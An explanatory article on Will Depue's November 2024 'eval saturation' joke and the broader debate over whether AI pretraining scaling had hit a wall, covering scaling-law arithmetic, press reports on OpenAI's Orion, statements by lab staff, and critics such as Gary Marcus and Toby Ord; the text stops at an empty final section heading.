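# Will Depue on scaling laws and the claim that AI scaling hit a wall

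## What the scaling dispute of late 2024 was about

Will Depue is a machine-learning researcher who worked for nearly three years at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Depue's web page lists work on the video generators Sora and Sora 2 and on the later training stages of several ChatGPT models, including o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-5. After a long break, Depue returned to start a small team on a project that Depue thought had a very small chance of leading to superintelligence, and then left the company. The page is undated, but it lists GPT-5 and Sora 2, which came out in the second half of 2025, so Depue left after that. Depue's documented part in the argument over AI scaling is small. It consists chiefly of a joke on X in November 2024 that the only wall in sight was a perfect score on the tests. The joke drew notice because it came from a named OpenAI employee just after news organizations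 had reported, citing unnamed staff, that the company's next large model was a disappointment.

### How developers train a language model

Pretraining is the first and usually largest phase of training a language model. Developers run a very large body of text through a neural network and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). The result is the base model. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that the many other techniques in modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that pretraining produces. If he is right, a stall in pretraining would sooner or later affect everything that developers build on the base model.

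Researchers track pretraining by its loss, also called log-perplexity, which measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. For each token in a test text, they take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, then average the results. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69. At a probability of one quarter the loss would be about 1.39, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Comparing two models this way requires the same test text for both. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, discuss a series of such measurements that OpenAI made of 13 of its base models on one fixed set of its own code. OpenAI published the series in November 2026, so it was not available to the people arguing in 2024.

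All training after pretraining is called post-training. It includes reinforcement learning, in which developers have the model attempt tasks and reward good answers. All these phases can be measured in compute, the number of arithmetic operations they take. The usual unit is the FLOP, which is one operation on one pair of numbers.

Developers can also spend compute after training, while the model is answering. The simplest way to use this inference compute is to let the model try a problem many times. Brown and colleagues, cited in the online chapter *Scaling Laws*, found that the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tries. OpenAI's o1, which appeared in preview in September 2024, instead wrote out a long chain of reasoning before it answered. OpenAI's charts showed o1's score on a technical benchmark rising with more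 training and also with more time to think. The newsletter Obsolete pointed out in *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* that the charts' compute axis was logarithmic, so equal gains in score required ever larger increases in compute, and that OpenAI had left the absolute amounts off the axis. Customers paid six times as much per token for o1-preview as for GPT-4o.

### The formula behind the word "scaling"

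A scaling law is a fitted formula for how pretraining loss falls as developers add parameters, data and compute. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, calls such laws one of the most critical empirical findings in deep learning, and describes their practical use as deciding how to split a compute budget between a larger model and more data. The version that made the idea famous comes from Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). For compute it reads

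L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where L is the loss, C is the compute and C₀ is a constant that the researchers fitted to their experiments. On a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes this is a straight line. Kaplan and colleagues fitted similar formulas for the number of parameters, with an exponent of about 0.076, and for the number of training tokens, with an exponent of about 0.095.

The exponent 0.05 is small, and most of the later argument depends on how small it is. If a lab multiplies its compute by ten, the loss is multiplied by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. A hundredfold increase multiplies the loss by 0.79, a cut of about 21%. To halve the loss, the lab would need 2^20 times the compute, or roughly a million times. Diminishing returns have therefore been part of the law since 2020, and a lab that needs ten times the compute for each successive 11% cut is getting results that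 match the formula.

Kaplan and colleagues had also concluded that most extra compute should go into a bigger model, with the amount of text growing much more slowly. The 2022 Chinchilla paper, by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, corrected this. It found that model size and data should grow at the same rate, so a lab with four times the compute should double both. It also added a constant to the loss formula to represent the loss that no model can remove, since text can't be predicted perfectly.

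Both papers report regularities found in experiments over a limited range. According to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a digest of the 2024 news from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the 2020 work varied model size from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and data from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The Chinchilla experiments went up to 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in the summer of 2024, has 405 billion parameters, about 25 times as many as the largest model in the Chinchilla tests. Neither paper had a theory that guaranteed the line would stay straight at that scale, so it was reasonable to ask in 2024 whether it had.

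The formulas also hold only under certain conditions. Loss falls predictably with model size as long as there is enough data, and with data as long as the model is big enough. If a lab runs out of fresh text and keeps enlarging its model, its loss will level off. This would not contradict the law for model size, which applies only when there is enough data. Weng therefore treats training with limited data as a separate case.

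### Three claims under one phrase

"Scaling has hit a wall" can mean several things, and people on both sides have switched between meanings without saying so. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose essays are debated in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, separated three questions in a later forum comment: whether the scaling laws still hold, how fast labs are increasing their training compute, and how much each tenfold increase helps in practice. A pessimistic answer to each question gives a different version of the wall claim.

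One version of the claim that scaling hit a wall is that the scaling law has broken. The evidence for this would be a series of training runs at rising compute with loss clearly above the fitted line. User complaints have no direct bearing on this, since the law predicts loss, not whether a model can fix a bug or draft a contract.

The claim could also mean that labs have stopped increasing training compute, or are increasing it more slowly. The scaling law could still hold perfectly in that case. Chips might be short, or the next run might cost more than investors will pay. A very large model might also be too expensive to run for customers, which Ord counts among the causes of a stall in pretraining. Ord estimates that the yearly increase in compute for the leading models has dropped from more than tenfold to less than threefold.

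The remaining version is that each tenfold increase in compute now adds less practical value than the one before. This too could be true while the scaling law holds. The loss is an average over all the tokens in a text, so it can fall because a model gets better at predicting tokens that hardly anyone cares about. Ord tentatively suggests one mechanism, which is that labs may already have trained on all the books, so the next data they add consists of things like Reddit comments. The loss would then keep falling as the law predicts, while the model learned little that a customer would pay for.

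Ord would not be surprised if the loss curve had no kink at all, but believes that compute growth has slowed and the payoff has shrunk, so that pretraining now contributes about half as much to AI progress as it did before GPT-4.

Some people use "wall" more loosely, to mean that AI progress as a whole is stalling. This usage goes back at least to March 2022, when the psychologist Gary Marcus popularized the phrase "deep learning is hitting a wall." A stall in pretraining would not establish this broader claim, because post-training and inference compute could still bring gains. Obsolete made this distinction in November 2024, concluding that the returns to bigger pretraining runs seemed to be flattening, which is a narrower claim than that deep learning as a whole is stalling.

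### What the press reported

The first of the November stories, from the technology news site The Information, was about a model that OpenAI called Orion internally and released the following February as GPT-4.5. In May 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that Orion would probably be significantly better than the previous flagship. According to the story, as quoted by Obsolete, some employees who had used or tested the finished model thought it was better than its predecessors, but that the improvement was far smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. One employee said it was better at language tasks but might not beat earlier models at coding, and there was concern that it would cost more to run. Employees and outside researchers blamed a shortage of good text. OpenAI had filled the gap partly with synthetic data, text that other models had written, and this had made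 Orion resemble those older models.

These accounts concern payoff, as judged by people who tried the model and compared its improvement with the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so they give little ground for saying that the scaling law had broken. One detail even suggests that it had not. According to the DeepLearning.AI digest, staff told reporters that Orion had matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through its training. If so, the rest of the run multiplied the compute by four, for which the 2020 formula predicts a further cut in loss of only about 7%. Outside estimates put the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at fifty times the compute or more, for which the same formula predicts a cut of 18% or more. The comparison is rough, because a model partway through a long run differs from one whose run was planned to end at that point, and the two generations also differed in data and methods. Still, employees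 who expected a second GPT-4-sized jump from a fourfold increase in compute were expecting more than the scaling law predicted.

The story is poor evidence that compute growth had halted, since it describes a company that had just trained a larger model. It does report that OpenAI was changing its emphasis by adding reasoning and other improvements after the initial training phase.

Reuters followed within days with a named source, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start the rival lab Safe Superintelligence. Sutskever had long been perhaps the most influential believer in scaling. Reuters paraphrased him as saying that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. His quoted words were vaguer. He said that the 2010s were the age of scaling and "now we're back in the age of wonder and discovery once again," and that "scaling the right thing matters more now than ever."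 Three unnamed sources also told Reuters of delays and disappointing outcomes at major labs trying to outdo GPT-4, which was by then nearly two years old.

Sutskever's remark is the weightiest item in the November coverage because it went against his own record. It is also ambiguous. By "results" he could have meant loss, in which case he was saying that loss no longer fell as the scaling law predicted, or he could have meant useful ability, as the three unnamed sources did. His call to scale "the right thing" fits the second reading better, since it assumes that scaling something will still work. Obsolete also noted that Sutskever had an interest in the claim, because Safe Superintelligence had far less money than its competitors and would benefit if the largest training run no longer won. Retellings soon made the claim stronger. Futurism wrote that Sutskever was describing OpenAI's own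 recent tests, a link that is missing from the Reuters sentence as Obsolete quotes it. Futurism also repeated a post by the data scientist Yam Peleg about a "HUGE wall of diminishing returns" at another leading lab, while acknowledging that this might be gossip.

Later the same week, Bloomberg widened the story to three companies. Its sources said that Orion had fallen short, especially on coding, and that Google's next version of Gemini was improving more slowly than hoped despite more data and computing power. Bloomberg also reported that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, was holding back Claude 3.5 Opus because it was not enough of an improvement to justify its cost.

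This is the clearest support for the payoff claim, because similar disappointment at three competitors is harder to blame on one botched run, and the account of Claude 3.5 Opus compares gain with cost directly. That account also shows how a shrinking payoff could stop compute growth, since a lab that cannot sell its largest model at a sensible price has less reason to train a larger one. The DeepLearning.AI digest describes all three companies as shifting effort from pretraining toward fine-tuning and multi-step inference. It puts the cost of the latest training runs at up to $100 million and cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the figure could reach $100 billion within a few years. But the sources were again anonymous, and they were judging the models against their companies' hopes. An outside reader in November 2024 could not tell whether the models were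 weak or the hopes were too high.

The companies' replies did little to clarify the dispute. Google DeepMind told Bloomberg that it was pleased with progress on Gemini, OpenAI declined to comment, and Anthropic pointed the reporters to a five-hour podcast with Amodei. Amodei said at the time that "we don't see any evidence that things are leveling off," but cautioned that the trend could stop at any time. Altman wrote on X that "there is no wall." Amodei could have been denying that the scaling law had bent or that the payoff had shrunk, and Altman's post was even less specific.

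## What Depue and other OpenAI staff said

Altman's denial was part of a short exchange on X, and Depue's post came first. On 13 November 2024, the day Bloomberg's story appeared, Depue wrote that "scaling has hit a wall and that wall is 100% eval saturation." Altman's "there is no wall" followed at 1:06 the next morning, according to *AI Quotation of the Year* (O'Toole, 2024), a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. Each post's number on X encodes the time of posting, and by those numbers Depue posted about eleven and a half hours before Altman. Some retellings print Altman's line first, which makes Depue's joke look like a comment on it. They also change "eval" to "evaluation."

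Altman told Depue, "You are an underrated tweeter." A user called David then asked about ARC, a set of grid puzzles by the researcher François Chollet that require inferring an unstated rule from a few examples. The question was fair because language models still did poorly on ARC, so the test was not saturated. Altman answered, "In your heart, do you believe we have solved that one, or no?" Five weeks later OpenAI announced a strong ARC result for its new model o3, so Altman may have been hinting at something real, though nobody outside the company could have checked that in November.

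Altman and Depue left readers to infer much of their meaning. Business Insider's *Sam Altman says 'there is no wall' in an apparent response to* (2024) treated Altman's four words as an apparent reference to the report on Orion. O'Toole read them more broadly, as a belief that AI would keep advancing to superhuman ability and beyond. At least one forum reader took Depue's joke seriously, as a claim that new models had stopped improving much because they had used up the existing tests.

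### The saturation argument

In the press reports, the wall was a limit on what a larger training run could deliver, but Depue's post jokingly uses the word for the top of the scale on which people measure the result. *Scaling laws and likely limits to AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more generally that the various metrics for AI progress will probably reach their limits, but that this does not mean AI capabilities will too.

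Simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose a model's ability on a test is measured in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, and each tenfold increase in compute adds one unit. Each added unit multiplies the ratio by about 2.72. A model that starts at 50%, or one right answer per wrong one, rises to 2.72 right answers per wrong one, or 73%. The next two tenfold increases take it to 88% and 95%. The gains shrink from 23 points to 15 and then 7, even though the model's ability is assumed to improve by the same amount each time. Another tenfold increase would bring the score to 98%. On a 100-question test, that is a difference of three answers, which could easily be luck.

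Scores can flatten whether progress is steady or dying out, so somebody who watched only the scores could mistake steady progress for a slowdown. The table below adds two cases. In the first, each tenfold rise in compute adds half as much log-odds as the one before. In the second, progress is steady but the test is much harder, so the model starts four units lower.

| Tenfold rises in compute | Easier test, steady progress | Easier test, each step half the last | Harder test, steady progress |
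|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 2% |
| 1 | 73% | 73% | 5% |
| 2 | 88% | 82% | 12% |
| 3 | 95% | 85% | 27% |

Both columns for the easier test flatten, and with real, noisy scores it would be hard to tell them apart. They differ on the harder test, where steady progress produces larger gains with each step because the model is still far from the maximum score. So if new models looked disappointing in 2024 because of saturation, they should have been pulling away from their predecessors on difficult tests.

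Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who had earlier worked at OpenAI, wrote that December that the opposite had happened. In a passage reproduced by Willison (2024), Clark said that talk of a wall was true "in a very narrow sense," because larger models were gaining less on challenging benchmarks than their predecessors had. This concession is more telling because Clark argued in the same passage that scaling was continuing through methods like those behind o3, and had perhaps sped up. Saturation cannot explain the smaller gains on challenging benchmarks, but a smaller increase in compute than in earlier generations might.

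Not all tests were saturated in November 2024. That month the research group Epoch AI presented FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that can take experts hours or days. Six leading models solved under 2% of them, compared with more than 90% on older mathematics tests. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who worked on reasoning, was delighted and compared it to "a fresh blanket of snow outside, completely untouched." Depue's remark is better read as a complaint about the tests labs usually advertised than as a statement about all tests.

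A very hard test can also hide progress. In the example above, a model that started seven units below even odds would score about 0.1%, and two tenfold increases in compute would raise its score only to 0.7%, even though it would have improved as much as the model that went from 50% to 88%. High scores can mislead too, because a model trained on the test questions can get a full score without having the ability the test was built to measure. Epoch AI attributed the older tests' results partly to this problem, known as contamination.

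The wall claim concerns pretraining, but a benchmark score reflects everything a lab has done to a model. A jump from 50% to 95% could come from a larger base model, from reinforcement learning, or from letting the model reason for longer before it answers. To isolate pretraining, researchers would have to compare base models trained with increasing compute, preferably on their pretraining loss, which has no 100% limit. Loss does have a floor, but the Chinchilla formula includes a term for it. Depue's post gives no loss figures and does not mention pretraining. It offers a useful reason to distrust flat scores, but no evidence that larger pretraining runs still improved models.

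Depue does not seem to have supplied that evidence elsewhere. Depue's known posts include no fuller defense of the joke, and none from the launches of o3 or GPT-4.5 returns to it. The later ones are mostly about other technical matters. By early May 2026 Depue was questioning a claim that someone had built a "subquadratic" model. A standard language model compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples that part of the work. In a subquadratic model the work would grow more slowly. Depue asked why, if the claim was true, the system handled only 12 million tokens at a time. Another post, offered as a lesson in research epistemics, asked "what can we infer from ~82% SWE-Bench?" SWE-Bench tests whether models can fix real software bugs, and Depue was more careful about benchmark scores here than the 2024 joke required. In June 2026 Depue defended using backpropagation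 through time, a way of training networks that process a sequence step by step, for very large models. Depue also posted that month about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

### What Depue's colleagues said

On 10 November, three days before Depue's joke, an OpenAI employee who posts as Adam.GPT responded to the Orion story and addressed pretraining more directly than Depue did. In the post, which Marketing AI Institute reproduced, Adam.GPT wrote that training larger models for longer "is absolutely still a thing," and that the o1 models had added a second dimension of scaling, the time a model spends on an answer. "Still a thing" could mean that loss was still falling as the formula predicts, that customers would notice the difference, or just that OpenAI was still training larger models for longer. The post included no numbers to settle which.

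Altman had been more specific about scaling laws in February 2024, though also in a joke. In a post quoted by Business Insider, he called them "decided by god" and said the technical staff determine the constants. This fits the 2020 formula, L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05, fairly well. On this reading, nature fixes the form of the curve, and researchers can lower the constant C₀ with better data and methods. Halving C₀ cuts the loss by about 3.4%, the same as doubling the compute. A lab could therefore keep improving its base models for some time without larger training runs. The post shows that Altman regarded the laws as dependable, but it predates the disappointing reports about Orion by nine months, so it can't count as an answer to them.

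In an interview with Garry Tan of the startup investor Y Combinator, published around the time of the Orion story, Altman said that models would get "so much better, so quickly," and named "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as the thing to be excited about in 2025. Both remarks could be true even if none of the gains came from pretraining.

Brown, Depue's colleague, explained that cost could limit scaling. At the TED AI conference in October 2024, before any of the November stories, he asked whether anyone was really going to train models costing hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars, and said, "At some point, the scaling paradigm breaks down." According to the formula, if a dollar always bought the same amount of compute, going from a $100 million training run to a $100 billion one would cut the loss by about 29%. Even if the law held throughout, the next thousandfold increase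 would be unaffordable.

Brown proposed getting around this by using more compute on each answer. His example was poker, where giving a program 20 seconds to work on a hand had reportedly helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. This was a good reason to try the same approach with language models, but weak evidence of how much it would help. Poker has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can explore possible continuations of a hand, which has no exact counterpart in a task like drafting a contract.

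By January 2025, worry among OpenAI's followers had given way to rumors that the company had already built AGI. Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl* that Brown complained of "vague AI hype" on social media and said that "plenty of unsolved research problems remain." Brown still thought that o1 represented a new way to scale, but added that OpenAI was at an early stage with it and had not reached superintelligence. Together, his statements amount to the view that pretraining alone would become too expensive and that reasoning offered another way to make progress, though nobody yet knew how far it would go. This is consistent with the November reports, which had also described OpenAI as turning to reasoning.

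The announcement of o3 in December 2024 supports the same conclusion. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the model "a step function improvement on our most challenging benchmarks," which implies that some of OpenAI's own tests were far from saturated. In posts collected in Zvi Mowshowitz's *o3 oh my*, OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese described o1 as "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning, and said that o3 came from "further scaling up reinforcement learning beyond o1." o3's improvement is strong evidence against the loose claim that AI progress as a whole had stalled, but it has little bearing on pretraining, because McAleese credited the gain to a later phase of training. When OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5, *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) called it a step forward in scaling up "pre-training and post-training," without separating the two.

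### How far to trust the insiders

OpenAI's staff had seen things that outsiders had not. Dan Shipper, who runs the media company Every, said the Orion story was "technically correct," but that casual readers would conclude the opposite of what people inside the labs were saying. In January, the writer Gwern Branwen, as quoted by Nolan, suggested that OpenAI employees sounded almost euphoric because they had watched the improvement from GPT-4o to o3. If he was right, their confidence was sincere and had a real basis, but that basis was reinforcement learning. An employee who had seen early versions of o3 could honestly say there was no wall while knowing nothing good about Orion. Depue, whose listed work was on later training stages and video, may have been in that position, though it is impossible to tell from one joke.

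They also had reasons to want people to believe them. OpenAI had raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, a record funding round according to Business Insider, from investors who expected the models to keep improving. Employees with equity stood to gain if others expected the same. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, had a similar interest, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had said in July that "we're not at diminishing marginal returns on scale-up." As a statement about loss, this would contradict the scaling law, which predicts diminishing returns. Scott presumably meant that larger models were still worth the money, which the anonymous sources came to doubt.

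For this reason, remarks that go against the speaker's interest, such as Brown's warning about cost, deserve more weight than the denials. Altman also told excited fans in January 2025 to lower their expectations a hundredfold, but his caution was limited, since he wrote on his blog the same month that he was confident OpenAI knew how to build AGI.

Interconnects' *Scaling realities*, written in the week of the dispute, concluded that scaling still worked at a technical level, but that improvement was slowing for users, especially average ones, and that OpenAI and others had oversold what was coming. That is a reasonable reading of the public statements, although the claim that scaling still worked rested largely on trust. OpenAI could have tested it in public by plotting Orion's pretraining loss against the line fitted to its earlier models, but it published no such plot in 2024. Labs keep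 figures like these from competitors whether they are good or bad, so the missing plot doesn't suggest that the result was poor. Still, Depue's readers needed a measurement of loss to check the claim, and all they had was a joke about test scores.

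## What critics replied, and the answers to them

No prominent critic seems to have answered Depue by name. Marcus came closest in *OpenAI's efforts at pure scaling have hit a wall* (February 2025), which he opened with the line "There is no wall." He attributed the line to Altman and did not mention Depue's joke. The critics were answering the general position of OpenAI and its allies. They wrote mostly about pretraining, which Depue did not mention in his post, and only some of what they wrote bears on test scores.

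### Marcus on scaling laws

Marcus had made his case in March 2022 in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, an essay for the science magazine Nautilus. He wrote that scaling laws "aren't universal laws like gravity" and called them observations that might not hold forever, like Moore's law, the trend in chip production that lasted for decades and then arguably slowed.

Marcus also argued that the labs were improving the wrong quantity. Kaplan's team had measured how well a model predicts words, and Marcus denied that this amounts to comprehension. He and the computer scientist Ernie Davis had given GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person with a cold who absentmindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks it and dies. The continuation is fluent, and such a mistake would barely change a prediction score averaged over millions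 of tokens. Marcus also cited research on models larger than GPT-3 in which scaling faltered on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

On the day of the Orion story, Marcus announced in *CONFIRMED* that language models had reached a point of diminishing returns. A day later, he added in *An AI rumor you won't want to miss* that nobody had ever given a principled argument that scaling would fix hallucinations (confident false statements) or failures of reasoning. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, soon accepted part of this, telling a company conference that scaling laws "are not physical laws" and that some skepticism was healthy (quoted in Marcus, *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, 2025).

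Defenders of scaling can admit this without weakening their case much. A trend that has held over many orders of magnitude is decent evidence about the next one, even if nobody can derive it from theory, and knowing that it may stop doesn't let a lab predict when. Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* made this reply in June 2022, noting that scaling had continued despite about ten years of predictions that it would break down. The weakness of the reply is that a trend about to end can have just as good a record as one that will continue.

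Marcus's evidence that the end had come was thin. It consisted of a podcast remark by the investor Marc Andreessen, a post by an editor at The Information, and a rumor about a second company, which he labeled as a rumor. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, objected to similar reasoning in a discussion of the Reuters story. He pointed out that Sutskever had left OpenAI before it trained its first model on 100,000 H100s, the Nvidia chips that labs then used for their largest runs, and argued that one disappointing run would prove little anyway. Several labs would have to try and fail at that scale to show a plateau, and he suggested giving them at least a few months. His argument is sound for the scaling law but weaker for the practical gains from scaling, since Bloomberg had described disappointment at three companies, though outsiders did not know how much compute each had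 added.

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, defended scaling but granted Marcus's point that test loss need not correlate with performance. He had heard nothing inside the labs to suggest that the laws were stopping, but he also said the curves were "starting to bend slightly away" from the expected line and that labs were straightening them by spending more. The curves already plot loss against compute, so buying more compute can't straighten them, and Lambert presumably meant spending on better data and engineering. If what he had heard was accurate, then in late 2024 adding only compute and text was already producing slightly worse results than the law predicted.

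Lambert thought the larger problem was the product. GPT-4 had already made ordinary chat, coding and mathematics workable, and he struggled to picture what a better chatbot would offer beyond robustness, which he called "hard to get excited about." A model that makes half as many mistakes may seem unchanged to someone who asks it three questions a day, although reliability is what Marcus wanted. Lambert expected the value to come from more specialized models and from agents, which carry out tasks on their own, with a larger base model as one component.

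Only Marcus's argument about measurement bears on Depue's joke. Both thought the tests were poor, but the joke implies that they missed some of the models' ability, while Marcus thought they overstated it. Strange Loop Canon's *Is AI hitting a wall* agreed partly with each. It allowed that the wall might lie in the methods of evaluation, but also held that models which looked human-level on each test were "still pretty far behind" on any real task.

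Harder tests can settle part of this disagreement. In December 2024, Dylan Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, published *Scaling Laws*, a long argument against the wall claim. They cited GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions on which people with doctorates scored about 70%. GPT-4 had scored 39% the year before, and o1 scored 78%. Depue's joke would lead one to expect a jump that large on a difficult test, and it is hard to attribute the jump to the test being easy. But o1 was a reasoning model, so the jump provides little evidence about pretraining, and exam questions are still quite different from the real tasks that Strange Loop Canon raised concerns about.

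### How much insiders know

In *Is AI progress slowing down?* (December 2024), the computer scientists Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor criticized both sides. They called it premature to declare model scaling dead. They argued that "scaling as usual" had ended with GPT-4 because models of that class had used up most of the readily available data, so everyone should have known that the next step would need new ideas. Nobody could conclude that scaling was finished unless labs had tried many such ideas and failed. One untested idea was to train on YouTube's videos instead of transcripts. The labs' unreleased models might have been disappointing, but they might also have suffered from technical trouble in training runs spread over several data centers.

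These critics mainly objected to deferring to people inside the companies. An insider may know how an unreleased model performs, but they estimated that this advantage lasts a few months at most because so many labs are close to the frontier, and a few months matters little in a three-year forecast. They argued that academia has as much technical expertise, and that whether scaling continues also depends on whether it makes business sense, which engineers are no better placed to judge. They weighed these small advantages against insiders' large commercial interest. Sutskever, for example, had reason to talk up scaling while OpenAI was raising money, but his interest had since reversed.

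The argument works well against Altman's "there is no wall," which reads as a forecast. It has less force against an employee describing the present. OpenAI announced o3 two days after the essay appeared, so those few months of private knowledge were what mattered to anyone asking in November 2024 whether progress had stalled. Depue's joke was about the present state of tests, which outsiders could partly check. The essay does bear on the joke where Narayanan and colleagues observe that reasonable people could disagree about whether progress had already slowed, because "capability" depends so heavily on how one measures it.

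SemiAnalysis suggested getting around the problem of trust by looking at what the companies were buying. Amazon was preparing 400,000 of its own chips for Anthropic at an estimated cost of $6.5 billion, and Meta was planning a two-gigawatt data center in Louisiana. Spending is better evidence of what executives believe than a post on X. It shows that they expected compute to be worth having, though they could have been wrong. It doesn't show that they expected larger pretraining runs to be worthwhile, because the same chips can run reinforcement learning or serve customers.

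Narayanan and colleagues were cautious about inference compute too. They expected rapid gains in the short run, mostly on problems with clear right answers. On exams, o1 had improved greatly in mathematics and physics, less in biology, and hardly at all in English. If a model translates badly because its training data lacked a language's idioms, more reasoning won't supply them.

A separate paper, *Inference Scaling fLaws*, studied what happens when a program keeps generating solutions until a checker accepts one. If the checker sometimes passes wrong answers, each further attempt gives an error another chance to get through. In many realistic coding setups, performance peaked and began to fall after about ten attempts. This qualifies Brown and colleagues' finding about repeated attempts, because a correct answer helps only if something can distinguish it from the wrong ones.

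Six months later, Patel and AJ (2025) reported in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* that reasoning models were getting better and cheaper on SWE-Bench, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs. Narayanan and colleagues had expected gains in domains like programming, because a computer can run the code to check whether it works. They had also noted that reasoning models did poorly as agents, but thought this looked relatively easy to fix.

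### Whether o1 changed the subject

At the conference where he called scaling laws empirical, Nadella also said that a new one was emerging, based on inference compute. Marcus, in *A new AI scaling law shell game*, accused the industry of changing what "scaling" meant. He wrote that it used to mean a lab could predict almost exactly how well a model would do from its data and training compute, and that companies had staked billions on those predictions. Now it meant only that a model would probably improve by some unknown amount if its makers kept adjusting something. GPT-4 had been better than GPT-3 in almost every way, but o1 sometimes did no better than GPT-4. Narayanan and colleagues suspected that companies were trying to save face, since o1 let them admit to trouble with larger models while saying they would scale something else.

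The charge is logically correct, because gains from reasoning do not show that a larger pretraining run is worth its cost. But Marcus overstated what the old law could predict. He said the industry had lost precise forecasts of usefulness, which the formula never provided. In *AI scaling myths* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor had already pointed out that scaling laws cover only perplexity, the exponential of the loss, and that no comparable regularity governs when a model acquires a new ability.

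SemiAnalysis replied with the same history Marcus had used in 2022. Processor clock speeds stopped rising in the mid-2000s, and anyone who judged computers by clock speed would have concluded that progress was over. But chipmakers put several processor cores on each chip, and computing power kept growing. SemiAnalysis argued that pretraining would likewise become one source of improvement among several. The analogy is good, but it implies that the original trend stalled. Programmers also had to rewrite software to use several cores, and some tasks gained little from them, much as o1 improved mathematics far more than English.

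Clark, who had conceded the wall claim only in a narrow sense, gave a similar answer. In the passage Willison reproduced, he said people now had to count the compute a model uses after training as well as during it. The Decoder quoted a blunter line from his newsletter, in which he said that everyone who claimed scaling was hitting a wall "is wrong." The milder version is more defensible, because o3 could refute only the larger claim. Obsolete's *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* records a change of mind. Its author had predicted that the next generation of models would disappoint, but came to think that progress was continuing and might be accelerating, primarily because of reasoning models.

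Only one of these replies directly addressed whether pretraining was still worthwhile. According to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic had finished training Claude 3.5 Opus, and the model performed well and scaled "appropriately." Anthropic kept it in-house to generate training data and judge answers for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which improved considerably without costing much more to run. If this is right, a large pretraining run can be worthwhile even if customers never see the model, and users who look only at releases would misjudge its value. SemiAnalysis gave no loss figures to support its claim about scaling. It also agreed with Bloomberg that releasing the large model did not make economic sense.

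### Ord on the price of reinforcement learning

By October 2025 the usual answer to the wall claim was that reinforcement learning had taken over from pretraining. Ord then used OpenAI's charts to argue that it was a poor replacement. On the o1 chart for AIME, a mathematics competition, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The training line was about half as steep, so Ord estimated that going from 20% to 80% by training alone would take about 10,000 times the compute. OpenAI's later chart for o3 showed a similar slope, with a 10,000-fold increase taking the score from about 26% to 88%.

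The estimate is rough but reasonable. Converting the scores to log-odds gives about 11,000 from the first chart and about 4,500 from the second.

These gains had nevertheless been cheap, because labs had started with so little reinforcement learning. Ord's example has it beginning at 1% of pretraining compute. Continuing it gives the following:

| Reinforcement learning, relative to pretraining | Total training compute (pretraining = 1) | Increase from the row above |
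|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | – |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 100% | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000% | 11 | 5.5 times |

Each row brings roughly the same improvement, but the last costs far more than the others. A chart from Elon Musk's company xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached the 100% row by July 2025. Ord estimated that matching the jump between two GPT generations would take about a million times more reinforcement learning. xAI had trained Grok 4 on 200,000 chips, so it would have to replace every chip with five data centers of that size. He concluded that labs might get one more cheap jump beyond GPT-5, after which most gains from compute would have to come from longer thinking, which someone must pay for each time the model is used.

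Ord's argument weakens the reply that reasoning had made the end of pretraining gains unimportant. It doesn't challenge Depue's point about tests, and it relies on a similar one, since Ord measured slopes in the middle of the scale, where scores can still change. Its main weakness is that the slopes come from one company's results in competition mathematics. They also depend on particular training methods, and better methods could produce more improvement from each unit of compute, as a lower C₀ does in pretraining. Narayanan and colleagues had noted that the price of a model's output was falling rapidly, which would also make longer thinking cheaper.

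Ord also assumed that pretraining had stalled. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a later forum argument, attributes much of the delay to a shortage of suitable hardware. Labs had the chips to train much larger models, but most of the machines available to serve customers could not run them efficiently. On this account, the next real step in pretraining would probably come in late 2026 or early 2027, so the experiment Nesov had asked for would take about two years instead of a few months.

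## What later models showed

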